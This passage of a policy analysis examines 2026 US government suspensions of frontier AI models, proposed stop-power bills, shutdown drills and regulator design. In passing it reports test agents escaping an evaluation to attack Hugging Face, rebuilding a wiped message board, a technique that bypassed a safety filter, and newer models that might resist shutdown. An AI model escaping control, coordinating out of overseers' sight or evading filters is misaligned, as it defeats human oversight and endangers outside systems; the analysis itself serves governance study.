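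If that is right, the suspension belongs in the bottom row of the table above, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said such information is far more useful to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. The government may have had other information that it did not publish.

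On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. According to the Atlantic Council, the commerce secretary's letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos would remain limited to approved American organisations.

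Bloomberg published the original order, but the government has not disclosed a specific threat or its criteria for suspending and restoring the models. The two sides negotiated the terms in private, so other developers cannot tell what would trigger a suspension or how to end one. The dispute over military uses of Claude makes the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and courts have disagreed on whether to block that decision, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. A White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate.

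### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models. The company said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. About 20 organisations took part. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case.

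OpenAI linked the arrangement to Trump's order of 2 June, though the order's voluntary framework did not yet exist. It also said its most capable version, Sol, had not reached the Critical level for cyber risk. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, Fortune reports. The public release came on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

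| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Order to suspend after release | Request to limit the release |
| Legal basis | Export controls | None made public |
| Evidence | Amazon's report, whose importance Anthropic disputes | Government tests, with no published results |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Terms | A new filter, cooperation on future models, and Mythos only for approved American organisations | Approval by the Commerce Department, with no published conditions |

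Even the approval is known only indirectly. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* attributes it to one person who spoke to Axios, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department immediately commented.

OpenAI might have agreed to the delay anyway. But it had just watched the government switch off a rival's best model at short notice, so it had good reason to think that refusing the request would be risky. Once a government has used a power, the threat of using it again can be enough to secure compliance, whether its purposes are good or bad. Here the government obtained something close to a licensing system for one model without a statute, and OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal.

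### Stop powers in three bills

Anthropic argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Three proposals would create such a process.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has happened outside testing, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage | A near-term risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
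| Decision-maker | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, which the secretary can renew | None | None reported |
| Appeal | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then the federal courts | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | None reported |

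Anthropic's draft is private, so its column is based on Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and press accounts. The other two bills are before the House. Lieu hopes to pass his bill before this Congress ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic more protection in June. The commerce secretary would have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before ordering a stop, unless the danger was too urgent. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, seen the information behind the order and received a decision within 30 days. The secretary would have had to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

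Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. An 18-day suspension could therefore begin and end without a judge considering the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to the appeals court immediately, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. The order would also have no expiry date, so the company would have to win to get its model back.

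A future administration could also get around the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders. That section would be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could avoid mentioning such a risk, as June's order did, and rely on export controls. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency and officer from halting a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. That would close the gap, but The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that the company would itself be subject to the rules it wrote.

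Asking a judge before suspending a model reduces mistakes but takes time. Suppose each day of waiting adds 0.2 units of expected harm and a mistaken suspension does 3 units of harm. A five-day wait would add 1 unit, so it would be worthwhile only if the judge prevented a mistaken suspension in more than one case in three. Congress could avoid much of this trade-off by letting the Commerce Department order a stop for five days and requiring a judge to approve anything longer.

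Both House bills would penalise companies for each day they disobey an order. The maximum penalty is $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year, under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act would also allow up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. Because the daily penalties accumulate until the company obeys, they are much harder to treat as a business cost than Europe's capped fine for ignoring a recall request.

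### The Hugging Face breach under each bill

**The FRONTIER Act** would cover OpenAI's internal test because, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it includes a power to restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. The bill's list of dangers includes escape from a developer's control and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight.

The size of the danger is less clear. The July attack did little damage, but the secretary would need to find a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. A secretary who shared Amodei's fears about more capable agents could probably justify that finding, but one who wanted to avoid a fight with OpenAI could justify the opposite just as easily.

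The order would also have come too late to prevent the break-in, since OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, but it could have kept similar tests from restarting. The bill's duty to report a loss of control would not have helped either, because OpenAI's staff had not recognised what they were seeing.

The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not apply to the breach. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. It also covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology in question, and OpenAI had not released the model.

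A government lawyer could reasonably argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. That argument would not solve the problem of revenue. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but the printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The sponsors could now amend the bill to cover tests that reach outside systems.

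Anthropic's draft covers both cyberattacks and escapes, but its threshold for harm is as high as the FRONTIER Act's. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge with evidence held mostly by OpenAI. Accounts also differ on what a judge could stop. Baker Botts refers to a model's "release or use", which might include internal tests, while Business Today refers to release or deployment, which might not.

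A much smaller power would have suited the July case better, such as letting a regulator pause one kind of test for a week whenever an agent reached the internet without permission. The pause would cost the developer little, so an official could order it without first predicting a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's staff had seen agents do this in late May. They would still have had to report it, but they wouldn't have needed to understand what it meant.

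### Does an untested stop count as control?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene in time to make a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to act. The definition separates technical control (whether a system can be stopped) from institutional control (whether someone has the authority, information and time to stop it).

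Their claim is convincing for technical control. Before July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had been using and wiped their message board. This seemed to solve the problem until the evaluations restarted and the agents built another board within days. Rep. Ted Lieu's office published a supporter's argument that no law guarantees developers can shut down their most powerful systems. His bill would require large developers to maintain that ability.

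This argument is less convincing for a legal power. A closure power might go unused because it is ineffective, or because it frightens every developer into obeying. Proving that the power exists would also be a poor reason to cut off millions of customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting a test in place of real use and warning against treating the number of stops as a score.

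Drills can test the technical part of a suspension with little disruption. A regulator could order a developer, without warning, to switch off an older model for ten minutes, then check how long the shutdown took, whether any agents were still running and whether customers' backup systems worked. Even after twenty successful drills, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. Success with an older model is also weak evidence that a developer could shut down a newer one that might resist.

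A drill cannot show whether an official would accept the consequences of a real stop. Stock exchanges avoid this problem by fixing the trigger in advance. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day. The halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Exchanges can do this because the trigger is easy to measure and the pause is short.

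Few events in AI could trigger a pause as clearly as a share price can trigger a trading halt, but an agent's unauthorised connection to an outside network comes close. A developer could set its systems to pause the run automatically when one occurs, and the regulator could test the mechanism by planting a harmless connection. Someone will still have to decide whether to pause a run when the danger is harder to measure.

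## One regulator or several, and who holds it to account

An official with the power to stop an AI model may stop the wrong one, or may give in when the developer complains. Both risks depend on who writes the rules, who pays for the oversight and who can overrule a bad decision. In the summer of 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan, based on an existing institution, for overseeing frontier AI.

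### Aviation, stockbroking and nuclear inspection

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that advanced AI models should be regulated like aircraft. They would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could act only on these risks, and the law would have to protect developers from political favouritism.

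This sounds like a single strong agency, but Amodei leaves open who does the testing. It could be the agency itself or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay also offers weaker versions of the power to block. In one version, the agency could not act on its own view of the danger. It could act only if:

- a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation;
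- the evaluator was unqualified, or too close to the developer;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or the evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

If an agency's staff thought a model was dangerous but a qualified evaluator disagreed, the agency would then have to let the model go ahead. This restrains a vindictive official, but it gives the most important decision to the evaluator. Anthropic therefore worries about "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

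In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. The body would write the tests and decide which models count as frontier models, and industry would probably provide most of its funding. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including those from other countries, would have to pass them before it could be offered in the United States.

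Hassabis's rivals praised his plan, with Altman calling it "thoughtful" and Anthropic's Jack Clark calling it "excellent", according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. But the body would oversee their companies, so their praise is weak evidence that it would do so well.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm matters much to its budget. If five AI developers paid equal shares of a regulator's budget, each would supply 20%. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the savings bank Washington Mutual provided up to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The regulator's examiners found serious problems at the bank for years but did little to stop them, and the bank failed.

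To reduce this danger, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that no AI company pay towards writing the standards, though industry could pay for shared testing equipment. Companies would also have to promise funding and access to their models together, for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

A private body may also be unable to block the release of an AI model by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. The court said the Constitution likely does not let a private body use so much power without government supervision. A private AI standards body that blocked a model could face the same challenge, so a public official would probably have to confirm its decision before it took effect.

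Altman's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. He said in February that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. In the Financial Times in July, he proposed a US-led international forum. It would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to the countries and companies that followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman adds, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), that elected representatives, not AI laboratories, must make the rules.

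The IAEA cannot close a reactor. Its inspectors report to its board, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council. The agency found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1993, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Altman's forum would have one advantage over the IAEA if it could withhold the best models from countries that broke the rules. But that threat would be weakest against countries with good models of their own, which are the ones the forum would most need to influence.

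OpenAI's June blueprint for the United States would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, before release. As Khan points out, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline.

### Private regulators that compete for customers

Jack Clark, who praised Hassabis's plan, had earlier proposed a different one with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Under their plan, called a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete on price and method. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcome. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments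 lack the knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that competition would reward whoever invented better oversight.

Their plan works best where the government can measure the outcome. For example, it could quickly see if driverless cars overseen by one private regulator crashed twice as often as those overseen by another. But it would have to rely on proxies to judge which regulator was better at preventing a catastrophe that had not yet happened.

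Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han tested the idea in a mathematical model in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They found that how the government pays private regulators can decide whether the market improves safety. If the government rewards them only for catching unsafe conduct, the market can easily fail. They recommend paying private regulators every time unless the government finds that one missed something it should have caught.

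Suppose, for example, that developers learn how careful their regulator is, and behave safely under a careful one but cut corners under a careless one. Careful checking costs a private regulator 2, and the government's payment is 10. A careless regulator spends nothing on checking and catches 20% of violations by luck. The government later discovers half of the violations the regulator missed.

| How the government pays | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
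|---|---|---|
| 10 for each unsafe developer caught | −2 | 2 |
| 10, unless the government discovers a missed violation | 8 | 6 |

When the government pays regulators for catching violations, a careful regulator deters its developers from breaking the rules, so it has no violations to catch and loses money. Under the other rule, a careful regulator earns more than a careless one, but only because the government discovers half of the violations that regulators miss. If it discovered fewer than a quarter, the careless regulator would earn more again. A market in private regulation therefore still needs public officials who can find the violations that private regulators miss.

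*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes making private oversight optional. A developer could submit to one of several government-authorised private bodies and in return get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball thinks several approaches should compete because a central regulator would adapt too slowly and nobody yet knows which approach is best. Because developers could stay out, the private bodies would have to offer them something better than the existing law.

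The reward is weakest for the developers that most need oversight. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and a 1% yearly chance that someone uses its model to cause a disaster costing billions. A court could take only the $100 million, so protection from such lawsuits is worth about $1 million a year to the company. If joining costs $5 million, it will stay out. A company with much more to lose would be more likely to join, but it would already have more reason to be careful.

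A more cautious plan is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The government would set minimum standards and would itself examine every developer that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. Private verifiers would come in only after officials had certified that enough good ones existed:

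1. The government carries out every examination.
2. For each type of risk, the government and a private verifier chosen by the developer both examine it.
3. Two private verifiers examine it, one chosen by the developer and one by the government.

Even in the last phase of ARI's plan, the government would carry out some examinations itself. Only the government could impose penalties or judge whether a developer's safety plan was good enough. ARI designed its plan to work even if a good private market never develops.

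The table compares the main designs. Its last row describes the present situation, which nobody designed as a whole. OpenAI, for example, has duties to the EU's AI Office and to several American states, and it delayed GPT-5.6 at the request of the White House.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agency, as Amodei suggests | The agency, within limits set by Congress | Taxpayers, developers or a common fund | The agency, directly or through a court |
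| Industry-funded body, as Hassabis suggests | The body's board, under federal oversight | Mostly developers | Nobody at first; later the body, probably with an official's approval |
| Competing private regulators | The government sets the goal, and private regulators write the detail | Developers | A private regulator can refuse approval, but under Ball's plan this costs the developer only its legal protection |
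| Overlapping authorities | Each state, country or international body | Mostly taxpayers in each place | Any authority whose law allows it, within its own territory |

### Do two regulators make fewer mistakes than one?

Suppose a regulator wrongly approves one dangerous model in ten and wrongly blocks one safe model in ten. A second regulator is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. The effect of adding the second regulator depends on how the two decisions are combined, as the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz showed for organisations in general in 1986.

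| Rule | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Approval from either is enough | 19% | 1% |

A second regulator can therefore make the public much safer or almost twice as likely to face a dangerous model. If both regulators run the same tests, they will make the same mistakes, and adding the second regulator will make little difference under either rule.

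Charter schools have faced the same choice. NACSA's *State Policy Recommendations*, published by the American association of charter-school authorizers, calls for at least two authorizers in every area, because a single hostile one could block a good school or close one without cause. Having two also lets the state strip a bad authorizer of its powers while schools still have somewhere to apply. These are good reasons, but they are mostly about protecting applicants. In the table's terms, NACSA recommends that approval from either authorizer be enough, which for AI would let a greater number of dangerous models through.

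The National Association of Charter School Authorizers recognizes that schools can exploit having a choice of authorizers, and it warns that a single lenient one can undermine all the others. It would bar a school that has failed its renewal from switching authorizers without the state's permission, and the school's record would move with it. AI developers could face the same rule if they had a choice of regulators.

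Banking shows what can happen without a single regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, changed its legal form and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which many bankers thought was more lenient than its previous regulator. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year. In 2010 Congress voted to abolish the Office of Thrift Supervision.

Overlapping authorities can make the public safer when a developer needs approval from all of them. But a developer refused in Europe can still release its model in America, so the more lenient authority determines which models much of the world can use. A common regulator avoids this and can compare all the developers by the same standard. If that regulator is wrong, underfunded or afraid of the president, though, nobody else can act.

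### What happened when banks had two examiners in turn

The best evidence on whether regulators apply the same rule in the same way comes from American banks. By law, federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the ratings, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), that federal and state examiners gave the same bank.

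Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported worse loans, lower profits and more capital relative to their risks. Banks did not choose which examiner came next, so weak banks seeking out lenient examiners are unlikely to explain these differences.

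Stricter examiners are not necessarily right, but in states where local examiners were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they received in the financial crisis. This comparison between states is less conclusive than the comparison within banks, since lenient states could differ in other ways. The economists attributed the leniency partly to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and partly to their having fewer resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

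The study supports arguments both for and against a single regulator. One body can treat developers consistently more easily than several can, since even trained examiners using the same rules disagreed. But nobody could have measured the first examiner's leniency without a second examiner for comparison.

Rotation would reveal much less in AI because there are so few developers. Suppose one examiner downgrades developers in 10% of examinations and the other in 20%. Detecting that difference with the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take about 400 examinations, or 80 years for five developers each examined once a year. ARI's plan for two examiners to assess the same risk at the same company would be more useful, because any disagreement would be visible immediately and someone could investigate it.

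### Capture and what people mistake for it

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture as the consistent or repeated diversion of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. A single bad decision therefore does not prove it. Suppose a regulator approves a model that soon breaks into a hospital's network. It could have done so for several reasons:

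| Reason | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Officials had become used to seeing matters as the developers do, after years of lobbying or job offers | Repeated decisions in the industry's favour that trace back to its efforts |
| Lack of expertise | The testers did not know how to find the danger | Mistakes in both directions, including safe models blocked |
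| Political pressure | A senior politician told the regulator to approve the model | Decisions that change with the government or favour its friends |
| Forbearance | Officials saw the danger but thought stopping the model would do more harm | A record showing that they had grounds to act and decided against it |

Each problem needs a different remedy. Higher pay may solve a lack of expertise, but it won't protect officials from White House pressure. Barring officials from industry jobs may reduce capture but make a lack of expertise worse.

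Capture can also produce strict rules. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Critics suspect the three chief executives of this motive, since their companies can afford heavy compliance costs that start-ups cannot. A strict rule is still worth having if it makes the public safer, so its opponents need to show that a cheaper rule would protect the public just as well.

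A regulator's lack of expertise can also expose it to industry influence. Officials who can't design a good test will ask the developers to help, as Hassabis expects the standards body to do at first. Khan notes that a regulator that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. The developers may weaken the tests without intending to, by proposing ones they already know how to pass. Hassabis would address this by having the body build up enough skill to write its own secret tests.

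The events of June and July 2026 look more like political pressure than capture, because the government acted against the companies' wishes. After the delay of GPT-5.6, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries, according to Fortune (2026). Officials may have had sound reasons for everything they asked, but the talks were private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials were protecting the public, pleasing the president or doing OpenAI a favour.

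### Can a regulator hire the people it needs?

All of these designs need public officials who understand frontier models, even if only to supervise the private firms that do the testing. CAISI is the obvious place to employ them in the United States, but it is small and has no power over developers. In 2026 it also lost experienced staff, including the safety researcher Paul Christiano.

The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have strengthened CAISI by authorising $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It would also have let the centre pay technical experts more than the ordinary civil-service scale, which stops a little below $200,000. If half the money went on computing power and each specialist cost $500,000 a year, the rest would pay for 100 people. That might be enough for five developers, though it is only half of what Anthropic alone expects to invest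 each year in its work with Accenture on embedded evaluation.

The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. It gives almost all the work, from licensing verifiers to advising on emergency orders, to a new under secretary of commerce, whose office it creates in one line of its definitions. The bill authorises no budget for the office, gives it no special power to hire experts and lets it charge only limited fees. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. Congress could still add money and staff, which may be missing only because the bill is at an early stage. But if the bill passed as introduced, the office would depend heavily on the companies for expertise, and one politician would choose its leader.

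Government agencies can offer higher pay. Congress lets the main bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission set their own pay scales. ARI suggests using the special hiring powers of a national laboratory. Nguyen and colleagues propose paying for students' education in return for a period of public service, as American intelligence agencies do, and trying to establish evaluation as a career. None of these measures would raise pay to the level at a leading developer, but some people will accept less to do work they think is important, as many already do at nonprofits such as METR.

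### How well the remedies would work

A regulator that has to publish its reasons for each decision finds it harder to treat two similar developers differently, and other developers can learn from those reasons what it expects. The reasons may also reveal how to misuse a model, so Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for cleared officials. Without a limit on what counts as classified, officials could hide embarrassing decisions as well as dangerous information.

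Appeals protect developers better than they protect the public. A company that is refused permission will go to court, but usually nobody with the right to sue will know enough to challenge an approval. If a regulator refuses 20 applications and approves 80, and gets 10% of each wrong, courts might correct the two mistaken refusals while the eight mistaken approvals stand. Over time, officials will also learn that only refusals cause them trouble. The law could reduce this bias by letting an independent body reopen approvals and by protecting employees who report that an approval was unsafe.

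**Fixed budgets** keep politicians and developers from punishing a regulator for an unwelcome decision. A levy on all developers, set for several years, would do this better than a fee for each approval. But a fixed budget soon becomes too small in a fast-growing industry. If developers' spending doubled every year, after three years the budget would be an eighth of its original size relative to that spending. Congress could link the levy to developers' spending on training, though companies would then have a reason to understate it.

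The evidence for **limiting officials' moves to industry** is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for private jobs in periods of intense enforcement. That suggests banks value people who know how to satisfy a tough regulator, which would give ambitious examiners a reason to be tough. A narrow rule, such as barring officials from joining a company whose model they recently assessed, would be easier to justify than a long ban.

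Outside review is the closest substitute for a second regulator. Another body could re-examine a random sample of the regulator's approvals and publish how often it disagreed. Because this body could not approve models itself, developers could not turn to it for easier approval. The National Association of Charter School Authorizers (NACSA) wants states to evaluate authorizers at least every five years, but a regulator of frontier AI would need checks every few months, since a fault in its tests could affect several generations of models in a year.

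ARI would also end its whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This forces a review, but it also lets the industry remove the regulator by persuading Congress to do nothing. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would avoid that danger but could leave a failed regulator in place.

### Should federal law override the states?

In the United States, binding rules for frontier developers currently come mainly from the states. A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. It can prohibit states from setting stricter requirements (a ceiling) or allow them to do so (a floor).

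Suppose the federal deadline for reporting a serious incident is 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act. One state then passes a 24-hour deadline and another passes a 15-day one.

| Proposal | The 24-hour rule | The 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act as introduced in July | Federal law overrides it | Federal law overrides it |
| Revision outlined on 19 November | It stands | Federal law overrides it |
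| ARI's blueprint | It stands | It stands, but a developer that meets the federal deadline also satisfies it |

Lori Trahan had not published the text of the bill she outlined as of 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a federal ceiling and is drafting his own bill, which would set a floor.

Override was already the most disputed part of the June draft. The draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them (Roll Call). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, objected that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it overrides (Roll Call, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework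 proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed its sweeping override.

The companies' main argument for a ceiling is that fifty different laws would be expensive to follow, but so far the state laws have been similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that resemble what the industry already does have become law. A ceiling would therefore save developers little now. It would mainly stop states from passing stricter laws later, when they know more about the risks.

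A floor has a democratic drawback that its supporters seldom mention. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so a strict California rule about training could in practice bind the whole country. Voters in Ohio would then live under a rule made by people they did not elect. This is more troubling for a rule that stops a model from being trained than for one that requires an extra report. Congress could let only the federal government stop training, while allowing states to require more reporting and audits.

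Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only if the federal system is at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. Even then, federal law would replace only the state duties it covers, and developers that complied with it could still be sued under state law.

When a federal override of state rules takes effect matters as much as how it is worded. Khan warns that an override can take effect as soon as a law passes, while the federal tests and auditors meant to replace state rules may take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act's new office would have 180 days to write its rules, and would then have to license verifiers. If California's duties lapsed on the first day, developers could spend a year or more with less oversight than they have now. Congress could prevent this by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement is operating.
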